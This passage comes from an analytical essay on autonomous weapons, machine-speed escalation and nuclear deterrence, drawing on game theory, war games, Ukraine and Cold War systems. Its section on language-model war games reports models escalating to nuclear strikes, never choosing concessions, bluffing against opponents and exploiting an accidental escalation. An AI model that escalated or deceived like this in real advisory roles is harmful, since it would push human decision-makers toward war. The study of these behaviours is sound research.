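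Falling behind in the speed race could be dangerous even without a pre-emptive strike, because the slower country might start a preventive war. A country that expects its rival to field a much faster force in two years has a reason to fight now, even if it expects no attack this week. The countries that started the pre-emptive and preventive wars Lindley studied had, on the whole, less than half the power of those they attacked, which he took as a sign of desperation.

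A first-strike advantage can also contribute to wars that begin for other reasons. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a page from a course on the causes of war, makes this point while accepting that pre-emptive wars are rare. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 20. Each expects $50-20 = 30$ from war, so both would accept any division that gives each at least 30, which means A's share can be anywhere from 30 to 70. If striking first raises the chance of winning to 60 percent, each expects 40 from attacking, and the range shrinks to between 40 and 60. At 70 percent, only an even split is acceptable to both, and above 70 percent no division is.

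A historian of a war over that territory would probably name the territory as the cause, and might be right. But the two governments might have found a deal if the first-strike advantage had been smaller. Reiter's count leaves out this kind of influence because it includes only wars in which fear of an imminent attack was the main motive.

Schelling's model is compatible with a long peace, since neither side strikes while both sides' fears stay below the limit. We therefore can't tell from the record how near the limit past crises came. Schelling compared taking such risks to Russian roulette, where surviving one turn does not show that the game is safe. But a theory that fits both frequent and rare wars is hard to test, and the rarity of pre-emption is still some evidence that leaders have usually thought an attack unlikely, or that striking first has had serious drawbacks.

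Caitlin Talmadge, another political scientist, drew on the Cold War in *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks* (2019) to argue that governments escalate mostly because of their political aims and strategies, and that new weapons are the means rather than the main cause. The United States and Canada, for example, could station swarms along their border without either fearing an attack. The decision to delegate is political too, as Work's hesitation and Hegseth's impatience illustrate.

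Much of this fits Schelling's model. Political aims largely determine how much a country prefers peace to a successful attack, and how likely it thinks its rival is to strike. Weapons affect how badly it would suffer if it waited and its rival struck, and so how high a risk of attack it can tolerate before striking first. When relations are good, each country thinks the risk is far below even a limit of 1/16. Between hostile governments in a crisis, the difference between a limit of 1/16 and one of 1/6 could decide whether they fight.

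Talmadge's objection is weaker once the software is running. Political aims explain why two governments would put swarms within range of each other and what rules they would give the swarms, but a change in those aims might come too late to stop an exchange like the one in the glint scene.

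## Evidence from war games, language-model simulations and the war in Ukraine

Researchers use war games to study crises between armed swarms because no government will stage a real one. Players act as governments or commanders in an imaginary crisis and respond to each other's moves. The players used to be people, but language models can now take their place. Neither kind of game uses real weapons, so the war in Ukraine is an important check on both.

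### When people play

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, built a war game that they described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Wong said in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that they wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions. In the scenario, China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems.

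In this game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. Wong recalled that the players had not expected it and could not manage it. Her team had wondered beforehand whether the machines might destroy only each other and nobody would care. But the fighting went on until people died, and "it was a different game after that".

The players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A government that gives its weapons more autonomy will find it harder to back down, which may help convince an opponent of its resolve. But it also gives up the human restraint that kept its responses small. If two governments each loosen control as a bluff, they could end up with the pair of forces most likely to escalate against their wishes.

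This was one game with one scenario, and the autonomous systems existed only on paper. The people in the room determined what the systems did and how fast they acted. The game therefore shows one way machine speed could cause escalation, but not how likely that is. League and Dawson (2026) warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most war games with human players have too few runs to support statistical claims, and that games push players to act when real leaders might wait.

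In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) used war games as an experiment. He put national security professionals into crises that differed in whether the other side had shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate. He backed this up with a survey experiment.

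A real crisis in June 2019 went much the same way. Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large, expensive US Navy surveillance drone, when relations between the two countries were already bad. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the lack of a pilot with keeping the incident from starting a wider war. President Trump said afterwards that he had called off a strike on Iran at the last moment because the deaths it might cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

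The two sets of games seem to disagree about whether machines make escalation more likely because they tested different decisions. Lin-Greenberg's teams could discuss the loss before choosing a response, and they thought losing a machine did not justify a strike. In RAND's game, machines responded before people could have that discussion. The multiplier is therefore low when people make the decision themselves and have lost only drones. Software lacks this restraint unless its designers add it, for example with a rule that the loss of an uncrewed aircraft never triggers return fire.

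This restraint also depends on nobody getting hurt. RAND's game changed when the first people died, and Lin-Greenberg's officers retaliated every time a crew was involved. An exchange between two swarms might stay limited until a stray drone killed people on a ship or in a barracks. Both governments would then be under pressure to respond to the deaths.

Drones may also cause more incidents. Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in his book *The Remote Revolution* that they make conflict more frequent but each conflict less likely to grow. The net effect depends on how much drones change the number of incidents and the chance that each one escalates. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a decade with crewed aircraft, and each has a 10 percent chance of leading to something much worse. They would average one serious escalation per decade. If drones triple the incidents but cut the chance to 2 percent,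 the average falls to 0.6. If drones cause eight times as many incidents, at the same 2 percent chance, it rises to 1.6.

Some of these incidents could be accidents. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about American and Chinese uncrewed craft in the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense, the main recommendation from the game was that the United States should lead in writing rules for how such craft avoid collisions.

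### Language models as heads of state

A large language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. It can play a president in a crisis by writing speeches, assessments and decisions, and it can play hundreds of games in the time people need for one.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had the same language model play all eight nations in an imaginary world. All five models they tested escalated to some extent and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes the reasoning of a version of GPT-4: "We have it! Let's use it."

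That study had no human players to compare the models with. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behaviour changed a lot when the scenario was framed differently.

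Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, wanted longer games in which players could build reputations and deceive each other. He ran a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The players led two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had the larger army.

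Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each action had a score between -95 and 1,000, but the models saw only its description. A single tactical nuclear strike (one on a military target) scored 450.

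The side with the higher score generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, announced to the models, when the side with more territory would win.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
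| Wins over other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 (tactical nuclear strike) or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850 (threat to destroy cities) or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Payne reports that at least one side reached the tactical nuclear level in 95 percent of games. Opponents backed off, choosing a lower level next, after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves, which include threats. Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly.

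GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, its highest action in a typical game scored 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward without using them. With a deadline, its highest action typically scored 900. In one 20-turn game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and once threatened a stronger action than it took. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted a conventional attack for turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes.

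The models forecast their opponents fairly well on average, and between half and two-thirds of their forecasts were within 50 points of what the opponent did. But between 6 and 11 percent of the time, they underestimated the opponent by 200 points or more. In the game against GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2's long record of restraint made Gemini's forecast worse, because the approaching deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to lose by holding back.

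In the games, as in the loop model, whether an exchange escalated out of control seems to have depended on both players' responses. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear part of the ladder on turn 4 and finished by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and went no further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and finished in 16 turns. But each pairing played that scenario only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

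### How much did the rules cause?

Payne's rules reward escalation. A player gains ground only by escalating further than its opponent, so two players who are both trying to win will keep trying to outdo each other. If each aims to go even slightly above what it expects from the other, the loop gain is above 1, whether or not either player favours nuclear war. The rules did not force escalation, however, as the long, quiet game between the two copies of GPT-5.2 shows.

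The instructions also encouraged escalation. One scenario told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". These are Schelling's payoffs for a nervous standoff, with an extreme penalty for waiting, so a model that attacks may simply be responding correctly to the payoffs it was given. Another scenario described the overthrow of the player's government and added that "all options must be considered".

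Both of these scenarios had deadlines, and Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story. GPT-5.2 may have become more aggressive because time was short, or because the whole country more often faced destruction in the scenarios with deadlines. He thinks time pressure is the better explanation, since each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios.

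The games also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. This resembles the false trigger in the glint scene, except that the player at fault had a chance to explain. Some chose to exploit the confusion instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opportunity.

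A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate a model's chosen action. It counts 46 of them in the 21 games. A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident raised a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. Payne gives the same account in his main text, although some of his footnotes state that GPT-5.2 made the choice itself. The 14 percent in the table therefore reflects the accident rule as much as GPT-5.2's behavior.

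King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 percent figure to threats, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts actual use of tactical nuclear weapons at about 75 percent of games. The difference may come from the order of the ladder, on which a threat to destroy cities scores 850, higher than an actual tactical strike. A count of everything from 450 upwards can therefore include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. According to the critique, even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above the tactical level in at most 11 percent of its moves.

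League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expected similar escalation but did not see it at first. Their models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

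League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objective a game sets rather than from a tendency in the models. Others blame the training text, which contains much more about threats and nuclear strategy than about compromise. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version can't settle this. Their game also differed from Payne's because players could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, changing only the objective in some and only the menu in others.

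If they are right, the danger depends on the instructions, which people can change. That would be only mildly reassuring, because the usual instructions could still be dangerous. A military has little use for software without an objective, and many governments would ask for something close to "settle the dispute on our terms."

More runs will not remove a bias that every copy of a model shares. League and Dawson describe a set of Napoleonic war games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of earlier events in the game. The models were apparently reproducing history. In a nuclear crisis, such a model might repeat the arguments of Cold War strategists because they are common in its training text, and a thousand identical runs would make this bias look like a general rule.

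None of these simulations tested weapon-control software. A program that steers a drone compares camera images with shapes it has learned, without reasoning about national prestige. The games also ran in turns, so they can't show what happens when machines act faster than people. They are better evidence about language models as advisers. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" but that models already help to shape what human strategists discuss. A model that never suggests a concession could do harm in that role, even though a person makes every decision.

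### Autonomous weapons in Ukraine

In Ukraine, developers on both sides have added software that steers small attack drones during the last part of their flight. These drones usually send video to their pilots by radio, and jamming often breaks that link as the drone approaches its target. With the software, the pilot selects a vehicle or building on the screen, and the drone then steers itself into it. This makes the drone harder to stop, but it is not an autonomous weapon by the definition used so far, because a person still chooses the target.

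A Russian drone that hit the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have gone further. The New York Times reported the case in August, and several outlets summarised its findings, including The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

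Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that Ukrainian commanders and the specialists who examined the wreckage believe Russian operators sent the drone to that particular petrol station. They think software then picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. Two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks contained the Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. Nvidia confirmed that the device was its product. It does not sell the computer in Russia, but anyone can buy one from resellers for a few hundred dollars.

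The drones had no antennas for remote control. That alone proves little, because a drone without them can also fly a fixed route to a fixed point. The specialists found stronger evidence in an unencrypted module, which contained code and pictures of the terrain. They concluded that the system had been trained to recognise and attack particular kinds of object, including propane tanks.

Most of this comes from one side in the war, and much of the physical evidence came from drones other than the one that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of guidance. She also called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous targeting.

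The headline of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) slightly overstates the drone's autonomy. According to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, Bondar has written that Russian technology of this kind is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. People chose the city and the petrol station. But if the investigators are right, software picked the final target, which would make the drone an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

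Much of the argument about such weapons concerns civilians. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* mentions the fear that a drone without a human operator may fail to tell them from soldiers. The strike shows less about the stability of a contest between two forces, because it involved a propane tank and no second machine was there to respond. It does show that cheap parts are enough for at least a crude autonomous weapon, and that such a weapon can miss its target.

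Machines do fight machines elsewhere in this war. Ukraine has built large numbers of interceptor drones, which chase Russian attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed and ram them or explode next to them. A pilot usually steers the interceptor using its camera, but software on some types can take over for the final approach. Most Shaheds fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

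### Has the fighting escalated by itself?

These duels contain very little feedback. If the interceptor hits, both drones are destroyed. If it misses, the Shahed usually flies on towards its target, because few Shaheds can shoot back. The Shahed's multiplier is therefore close to zero, which makes the loop gain close to zero too, however automatic the two drones are.

The drone war as a whole has still grown enormously. Jamming led to drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, and large Russian attacks gave Ukraine a reason to build cheap interceptors in large numbers. Each side adapted to the other's changes, but each round took weeks or months, and people decided what to build and how many to launch. This looks much more like Richardson's arms race, carried on during a war, than like a flash war.

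No flash war is publicly known to have occurred, in Ukraine or elsewhere. This is slight evidence that the danger is lower, and stronger evidence against the view that automated weapons would run out of control as soon as armies used them. But outsiders would struggle to tell a runaway exchange in Ukraine from an attack a commander had ordered, because both armies keep their records secret.

The bigger problem is that the war in Ukraine began before autonomous weapons were deployed there. It therefore can't be used to test whether a false signal could start a war between countries at peace, and it is weak evidence about the incentive to strike first.

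A war can also hide how strongly a country would respond to an attack. If a country already launches all 100 drones it can produce each day, it will still launch 100 when the enemy doubles its own attacks, and an analyst would conclude that it does not respond. In peacetime, the same government might have kept most of its drones on the ground and answered one attack with 50 drones. Russia and Ukraine have not used everything they have, since Russia has not used its nuclear weapons, but people make that decision rather than machines.

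Two automated forces have hardly ever been close together in a crisis before any shooting, as they are in the glint scene, so the absence of this situation from the list of causes of war is weak evidence that it is safe. Even ten such standoffs without a disaster would leave a lot of doubt. If each had a one in four chance of escalating out of control, all ten would still end without disaster about 6 percent of the time.

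## Whether deterrence stays stable when machines respond

A defender of deterrence can still expect governments to avoid war while accepting that automated battles are hard to predict, that exchanges of fire can escalate out of control, and that surprise sometimes gives an advantage. On this view, machine speed does little to help an attacker whose victim can still do terrible damage in return.

### What retaliation does to the value of speed

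If a country has 200 nuclear missiles on trucks and submarines, and an attacker is fast and accurate enough to destroy each one with 95 percent probability, an average of ten missiles would survive. If the hits are independent, the chance that none survives is $0.95^{200}$, or less than 1 in 28,000. As Horowitz and colleagues point out, a single missed weapon could destroy a city, so even a low chance of missing one may be enough to deter the attack. When both sides have this second-strike capability, strategists speak of mutually assured destruction.

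Retaliation also makes false alarms less dangerous. In the earlier example of Schelling's model, where peace was worth 3, a country did better to strike once it put the chance of being attacked above one in six. If any attack brings retaliation, striking might be worth -100 whatever the other side does, and waiting while the other side strikes might be worth -105. Striking a peaceful opponent is then 103 points worse than waiting, while striking a hostile one is only 5 points better. The threshold rises to $103/108$, or about 95 percent, so an alarm would have to be almost certain to be real before it gave either side a reason to attack.

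Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government that trusts its missiles to survive gains little by letting a program decide faster, because it can wait for better information. He expects the riskiest uses of AI in countries that doubt their own forces, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan. Autocrats may also want fewer soldiers involved in a launch, because they fear disobedience. However, most militaries want weapons that work, and most leaders want to keep control over escalation. Better warning software might even slow decisions down, because a president who learns of a launch three minutes sooner has more time to think.

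Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, doubts that anyone can yet make even a weak empirical claim about this. Governments' promises fit his expectation only partly. The United States, Britain and France have said they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons. But China has said the same, even though its officials, according to Horowitz and colleagues, worry that their warning systems would miss a disarming attack. Promises are also easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what governments will build.

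### A response that cannot lose its nerve

A side can have the weapons to retaliate and still not be believed when it threatens to use them. Say A wants to seize an island from B, a loss of 20 for B, and B threatens a nuclear response. If B carried out the threat, it would be hit with nuclear weapons too, a loss of 100. Once the island is gone, B does better to accept losing it. If A can work this out beforehand, the threat won't protect the island.

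A machine that retaliates automatically would solve this problem. A would have to expect a nuclear war even if B's leaders no longer wanted one, and B would be safer because its leaders could not back down. An article in War on the Rocks argues that nobody has to stay resolute if nobody can recall the weapon, but that the machine's fixed goals then determine whether the crisis escalates.

Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more convincing. In their survey experiment, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), British members of parliament and members of the public read a scenario in which Russia threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon. Some also read that President Putin had announced a fully automatic response, in which AI would launch if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. According to a summary in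 War on the Rocks, those respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down.

The announcement alone had this effect, but on people answering a survey, who tend to accept its premises. A government would ask its spies whether the system existed and was switched on, and Schwartz and Horowitz concede that doubt about this could weaken the threat. The result is also less reassuring than it seems, because a more credible threat helps a country that wants to take an island as much as one that wants to keep it.

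### The Cuban blockade with autonomous ships

In October 1962 the US Navy blockaded Cuba to stop Soviet ships from delivering weapons. Horowitz imagined a version, retold by the Lowy Institute, in which the American ships carry autonomous weapons that fire at any Soviet ship crossing the blockade line. If the Soviets know this, they make the last decision for or against war, and they may be more likely to turn back.

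An example with invented payoffs shows how much depends on what Moscow believes. Suppose turning back is worth 0 to Moscow, getting through is worth 4, and coming under fire is worth -16. Moscow should then turn back if the chance of coming under fire is above 20 percent. If it thinks an American captain would fire only one time in ten, it keeps going against crewed ships, but it turns back if it is certain that the guns are automatic.

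Between these cases, let $q$ be the probability that Moscow gives to the guns being automatic. The chance of coming under fire is

$$q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.9q,$$

which passes 20 percent when $q$ is above one in nine. With these numbers, a modest suspicion is enough, and a bluff might work. But if Moscow puts $q$ at 10 percent and the guns really are automatic, its ships sail on and the guns fire. A human captain would probably have let them through, so in this case automation has turned a likely American climbdown into a certain fight.

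Horowitz worries that Washington would struggle to prove its claim, because an automatic gun can look exactly like one controlled by a sailor, and its software could be changed after a demonstration. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who tears out the steering wheel and throws it from the window will probably win, because the other driver can see that he is unable to swerve. If he can't throw it out, he has given up the ability to swerve without being able to prove it.

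The guns would also have to spare ships that obey. A Soviet freighter might cross the line because its engine had died or its captain had not received the order to turn back. If ships that tried to obey still had a one in four chance of coming under fire, turning back would be worth -4 on average, and Moscow would turn its ships back only if crossing carried a risk above 40 percent. Nautilus Institute's *cyber operations and nuclear weapons* argues more generally that a weapon that might go off even if its target complies gives the target little reason to comply.

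Moscow could also send uncrewed ships programmed to keep sailing. If both governments did this without convincing each other of their commitment, the ships would collide because no crew could turn them back. Automatic commitment prevents conflict only if one side commits first, the other sees it, and the other can still change course.

### What Perimeter was for

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine for nuclear war with a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Horowitz and colleagues pieced together how it was supposed to work, largely from interviews with former Soviet officials. Someone would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors for light, radiation, ground shocks and pressure would then detect any nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command.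 If no order to halt came within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could then launch rockets that would transmit launch codes to the missile silos while flying across the country.

In this account, Perimeter bypassed the normal chain of command but left the final decision to a person. A junior officer deep underground, with no word from Moscow and a machine reporting nuclear explosions, would have had little reason to refuse, but he could have. That made Perimeter less automatic than the guns in the blockade story. Some former officials, however, said the Soviet Union had studied the idea, and perhaps built the system, but never put it into service. Others said it was active but did not make clear how automated it was.

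Moscow kept Perimeter, its system for ensuring nuclear retaliation, secret from the United States, so it could not have worked as a threat. Former Soviet officers said its purpose was to calm their own leaders. A leader who receives an unclear warning may feel he has to launch before an attack destroys his missiles or kills him. If a system will ensure retaliation after his death, he can wait. This kind of automation works even if the adversary doesn't know about it, so nobody has to prove to the adversary what the software does.

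The design also meant that the system could act by mistake only if several failures happened at once. If a false detection and a loss of communications each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening during a crisis, and were independent, both would happen in one crisis in a million. But a Soviet warhead that exploded by accident near a command post could cause both.

The United States automated less. From 1968 it had a system that could deliver launch orders even if an attack destroyed the command centres, but a person had to start it first. Some American experts later proposed having AI control nuclear weapons. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticised this plan partly because people tend to trust the output of automated systems.

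### When nobody can forecast the winner

Deterrence also depends on what governments expect from a fight. A cautious government might avoid a battle between swarms because it can't predict the result. James Fearon's 1995 bargaining theory of war helps show when such uncertainty deters war. Because war destroys lives and wealth, there is normally some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting, but they can miss it if each overestimates how well it would do in a war.

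Let $V$ be the value of what they dispute, $c_A$ and $c_B$ the costs of war to each side, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ each side's own estimate of its chance of winning. A will accept any share worth at least $p_AV-c_A$, and B any share worth at least $p_BV-c_B$. Both can be satisfied if these add up to no more than $V$, which means

$$p_A+p_B-1 \le \frac{c_A+c_B}{V}.$$

The left side measures how far the two estimates together exceed 100 percent. If the territory is worth 100 and a war would inflict losses worth 20 on each opponent, as in the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, the right side is 0.4. If each opponent thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, each demands at least 45 and they can still agree. If each thinks it has a 75 percent chance, each demands at least 55, and no division is possible because the demands total at least 110.

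Two governments that admit they have no idea who would win would each put their chance of winning at 50 percent. Those estimates add up to 100 percent, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. If the governments dislike risk, they would be even more willing to compromise. Admitted uncertainty therefore favours peace, and the danger comes from false confidence. Automated weapons may produce a lot of false confidence, because each army tests its software against its own imitation of the enemy and fields the version that scores best. Both could sincerely report an 80 percent success rate, although at least one of them must be wrong about its chances in a real war.

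Governments could correct this by comparing evidence, but Fearon pointed out that they have reasons to bluff and to hide what they can do. They have a further reason to hide what their software can do, because a rival who sees how a swarm fights can train against it, as the Go attackers trained against KataGo. A government that demonstrates its swarm convincingly may therefore lose the advantage it wanted to show.

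Horowitz expects people to be most overconfident in a technology when it is new. After some accidents they may trust it too little, and with experience their expectations come closer to reality. If automated warfare follows this pattern, its early years could be the most dangerous. He adds that not every technology follows it, and that a little too much distrust of a missile-warning system may be useful.

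Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* offers historical evidence that wars often begin when an attacker believes new technology or a clever plan will bring quick victory, as Germany did in 1914 and the United States did in Iraq in 2003. The examples are all wars, though, so they don't show how often equally confident governments stayed at peace.

The costs in Fearon's condition explain why nuclear deterrence can hold even when both sides are overconfident. If war would cost each side at least half the value of the territory, some deal is acceptable to both, even if both are certain of winning. A nuclear war would cost far more than that. But if war costs each side only 5 because machines do most of the fighting, no deal is acceptable to both when each puts its chance of winning at 60 percent.

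### Can machines find the weapons meant for retaliation?

Uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed gives an attacker a reason to hold back, since it may not have found every submarine, but it also gives a defender that isn't sure its submarines are hidden a reason to strike early or loosen control over its weapons. Nuclear stability may therefore depend most on whether autonomous systems can find those submarines, or at least on whether governments believe they can.

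Horowitz and colleagues think people exaggerate the threat to submarines. Attackers would have to detect a submarine, identify it, fix its position, track it until a weapon arrived, and then hit it. If each of these five steps worked 90 percent of the time, an attack on one submarine would succeed 59 percent of the time, and an attack on four would hit all of them 12 percent of the time. Even if each step worked 99 percent of the time, at least one of the four would escape in nearly one attempt in five.

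Physical limits make it unlikely that underwater drones could track missile submarines reliably. Small drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and gliders that draw power from differences in water temperature are too slow to follow a submarine. Radio barely works underwater, so drones can share only a little data over short distances unless they use surface relays, which an enemy can jam. Watching narrow passages would take fewer sensors, but only Chinese and British missile submarines have to use such passages to reach their main targets, and China also has mobile missiles on land.

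This reassuring calculation is weak because it assumes that finding one submarine would not make the others easier to find. If one discovery, such as a sound that every submarine of a class makes, revealed the whole fleet, the chance of finding all four would be nearly as high as the chance of finding one. An attacker would still need weapons near all of them at once, but the number of submarines would offer less protection.

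Mobile missiles are easier to see. Some analysts have suggested tracking them with drones and with satellites that pass over the roads every 24 minutes. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 16 kilometres away by the next pass, and crews can use tunnels and decoys. Software that sorts images quickly would help an attacker, but Horowitz notes that the attacker would have to find all the launchers, send their locations to its forces and hit them before they moved again. He allows that the danger would increase if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts expect.

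The links between leaders and their weapons may be a more serious problem. Some countries use the same command systems for nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack meant only to blind an army could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory. A government that expects to lose its leaders or communications within hours might let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or might itself plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Either policy would make a false alarm more dangerous, even if every submarine were safe.

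A government could also take such steps because of a threat that does not exist. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) warns that software-based military capabilities are hard for outsiders to judge, and that a state might act only because it believes its retaliation could fail.

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer program called VRYAN that compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to tell leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. This feedback contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during a NATO exercise.

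Some countries may respond by automating the retaliatory weapon. In 2018 Putin announced an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, as an answer to American missile defences. At its reported speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, to New York. Because Poseidon might get past defences that stop missiles, it could make Russia slightly more confident that it could retaliate, although it can reach only coastal targets. But if nobody could recall it, it could still hit its target even if the two governments agreed to end the war while it was on its way.

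### More safety at the top, more clashes below

If confidence in retaliation convinces two countries that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight small ones. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this effect in 1965, and it is now called the stability-instability paradox. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought for about two months around Kargil, in Kashmir. Horowitz and colleagues mention that Poseidon could have this effect by making the Kremlin more willing to take risks.

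Making each clash less likely to lead to nuclear war can make nuclear war more likely overall, because governments may then enter more clashes. Suppose a government would gain 2 units from a small clash and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If a clash has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss is 10, and the government avoids it. If better safeguards reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 1, and the clash looks worthwhile. Five such clashes a decade would bring about a 0.5 percent chance of nuclear war in that decade, up from almost none when the government avoided them.

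Drones can make small clashes more tempting, and their software could also make these clashes more dangerous than governments realise. Suppose leaders are willing to start a clash because they believe the chance of nuclear war is 1 in 1,000. An untested interaction between the two sides' weapons might raise that chance to 1 in 100, but the higher risk would discourage the two governments only if they knew about it.

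### When the deterrence reply succeeds

Deterrence can affect even two non-nuclear swarms through the rules their governments give them. Losing a swarm might do a country 2 points of harm. If shooting back would save the swarm but add a 3 percent chance of a war that does 100 points of harm, the expected harm from shooting back is 3 points, so the country should program the swarm to accept the loss. This reduces the loop gain to zero. If the swarm is protecting the country's only bomber base, whose loss would do 40 points of harm, the same calculation favours shooting back. A government can therefore safely program restraint only if its ability to retaliate does not depend on winning the first few seconds.

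The other side must also believe that the ability to retaliate will survive an attack. Submarines, dispersed missiles and spare command posts are more convincing than automatic threats because a rival can count at least some of them but can't inspect the software behind an automatic threat. Finally, both sides must expect heavy losses from war compared with what they might win. Otherwise, two overconfident governments may fail to find a deal.

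Russia and the United States largely meet these conditions for a deliberate nuclear attack, and faster drones are unlikely to change that soon. Two smaller countries without nuclear weapons might meet none of them. If each keeps its drones at a few airfields and expects to win with few losses, both have a reason to strike first and to write software that shoots back immediately.

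## Whether people would stop a runaway exchange

Even if two governments program their weapons to shoot back immediately, someone watching may still stop the exchange. People who expect this usually cite the Cold War, when officers on both sides received computer warnings of a nuclear attack and decided the warnings were wrong.

### Two false alarms

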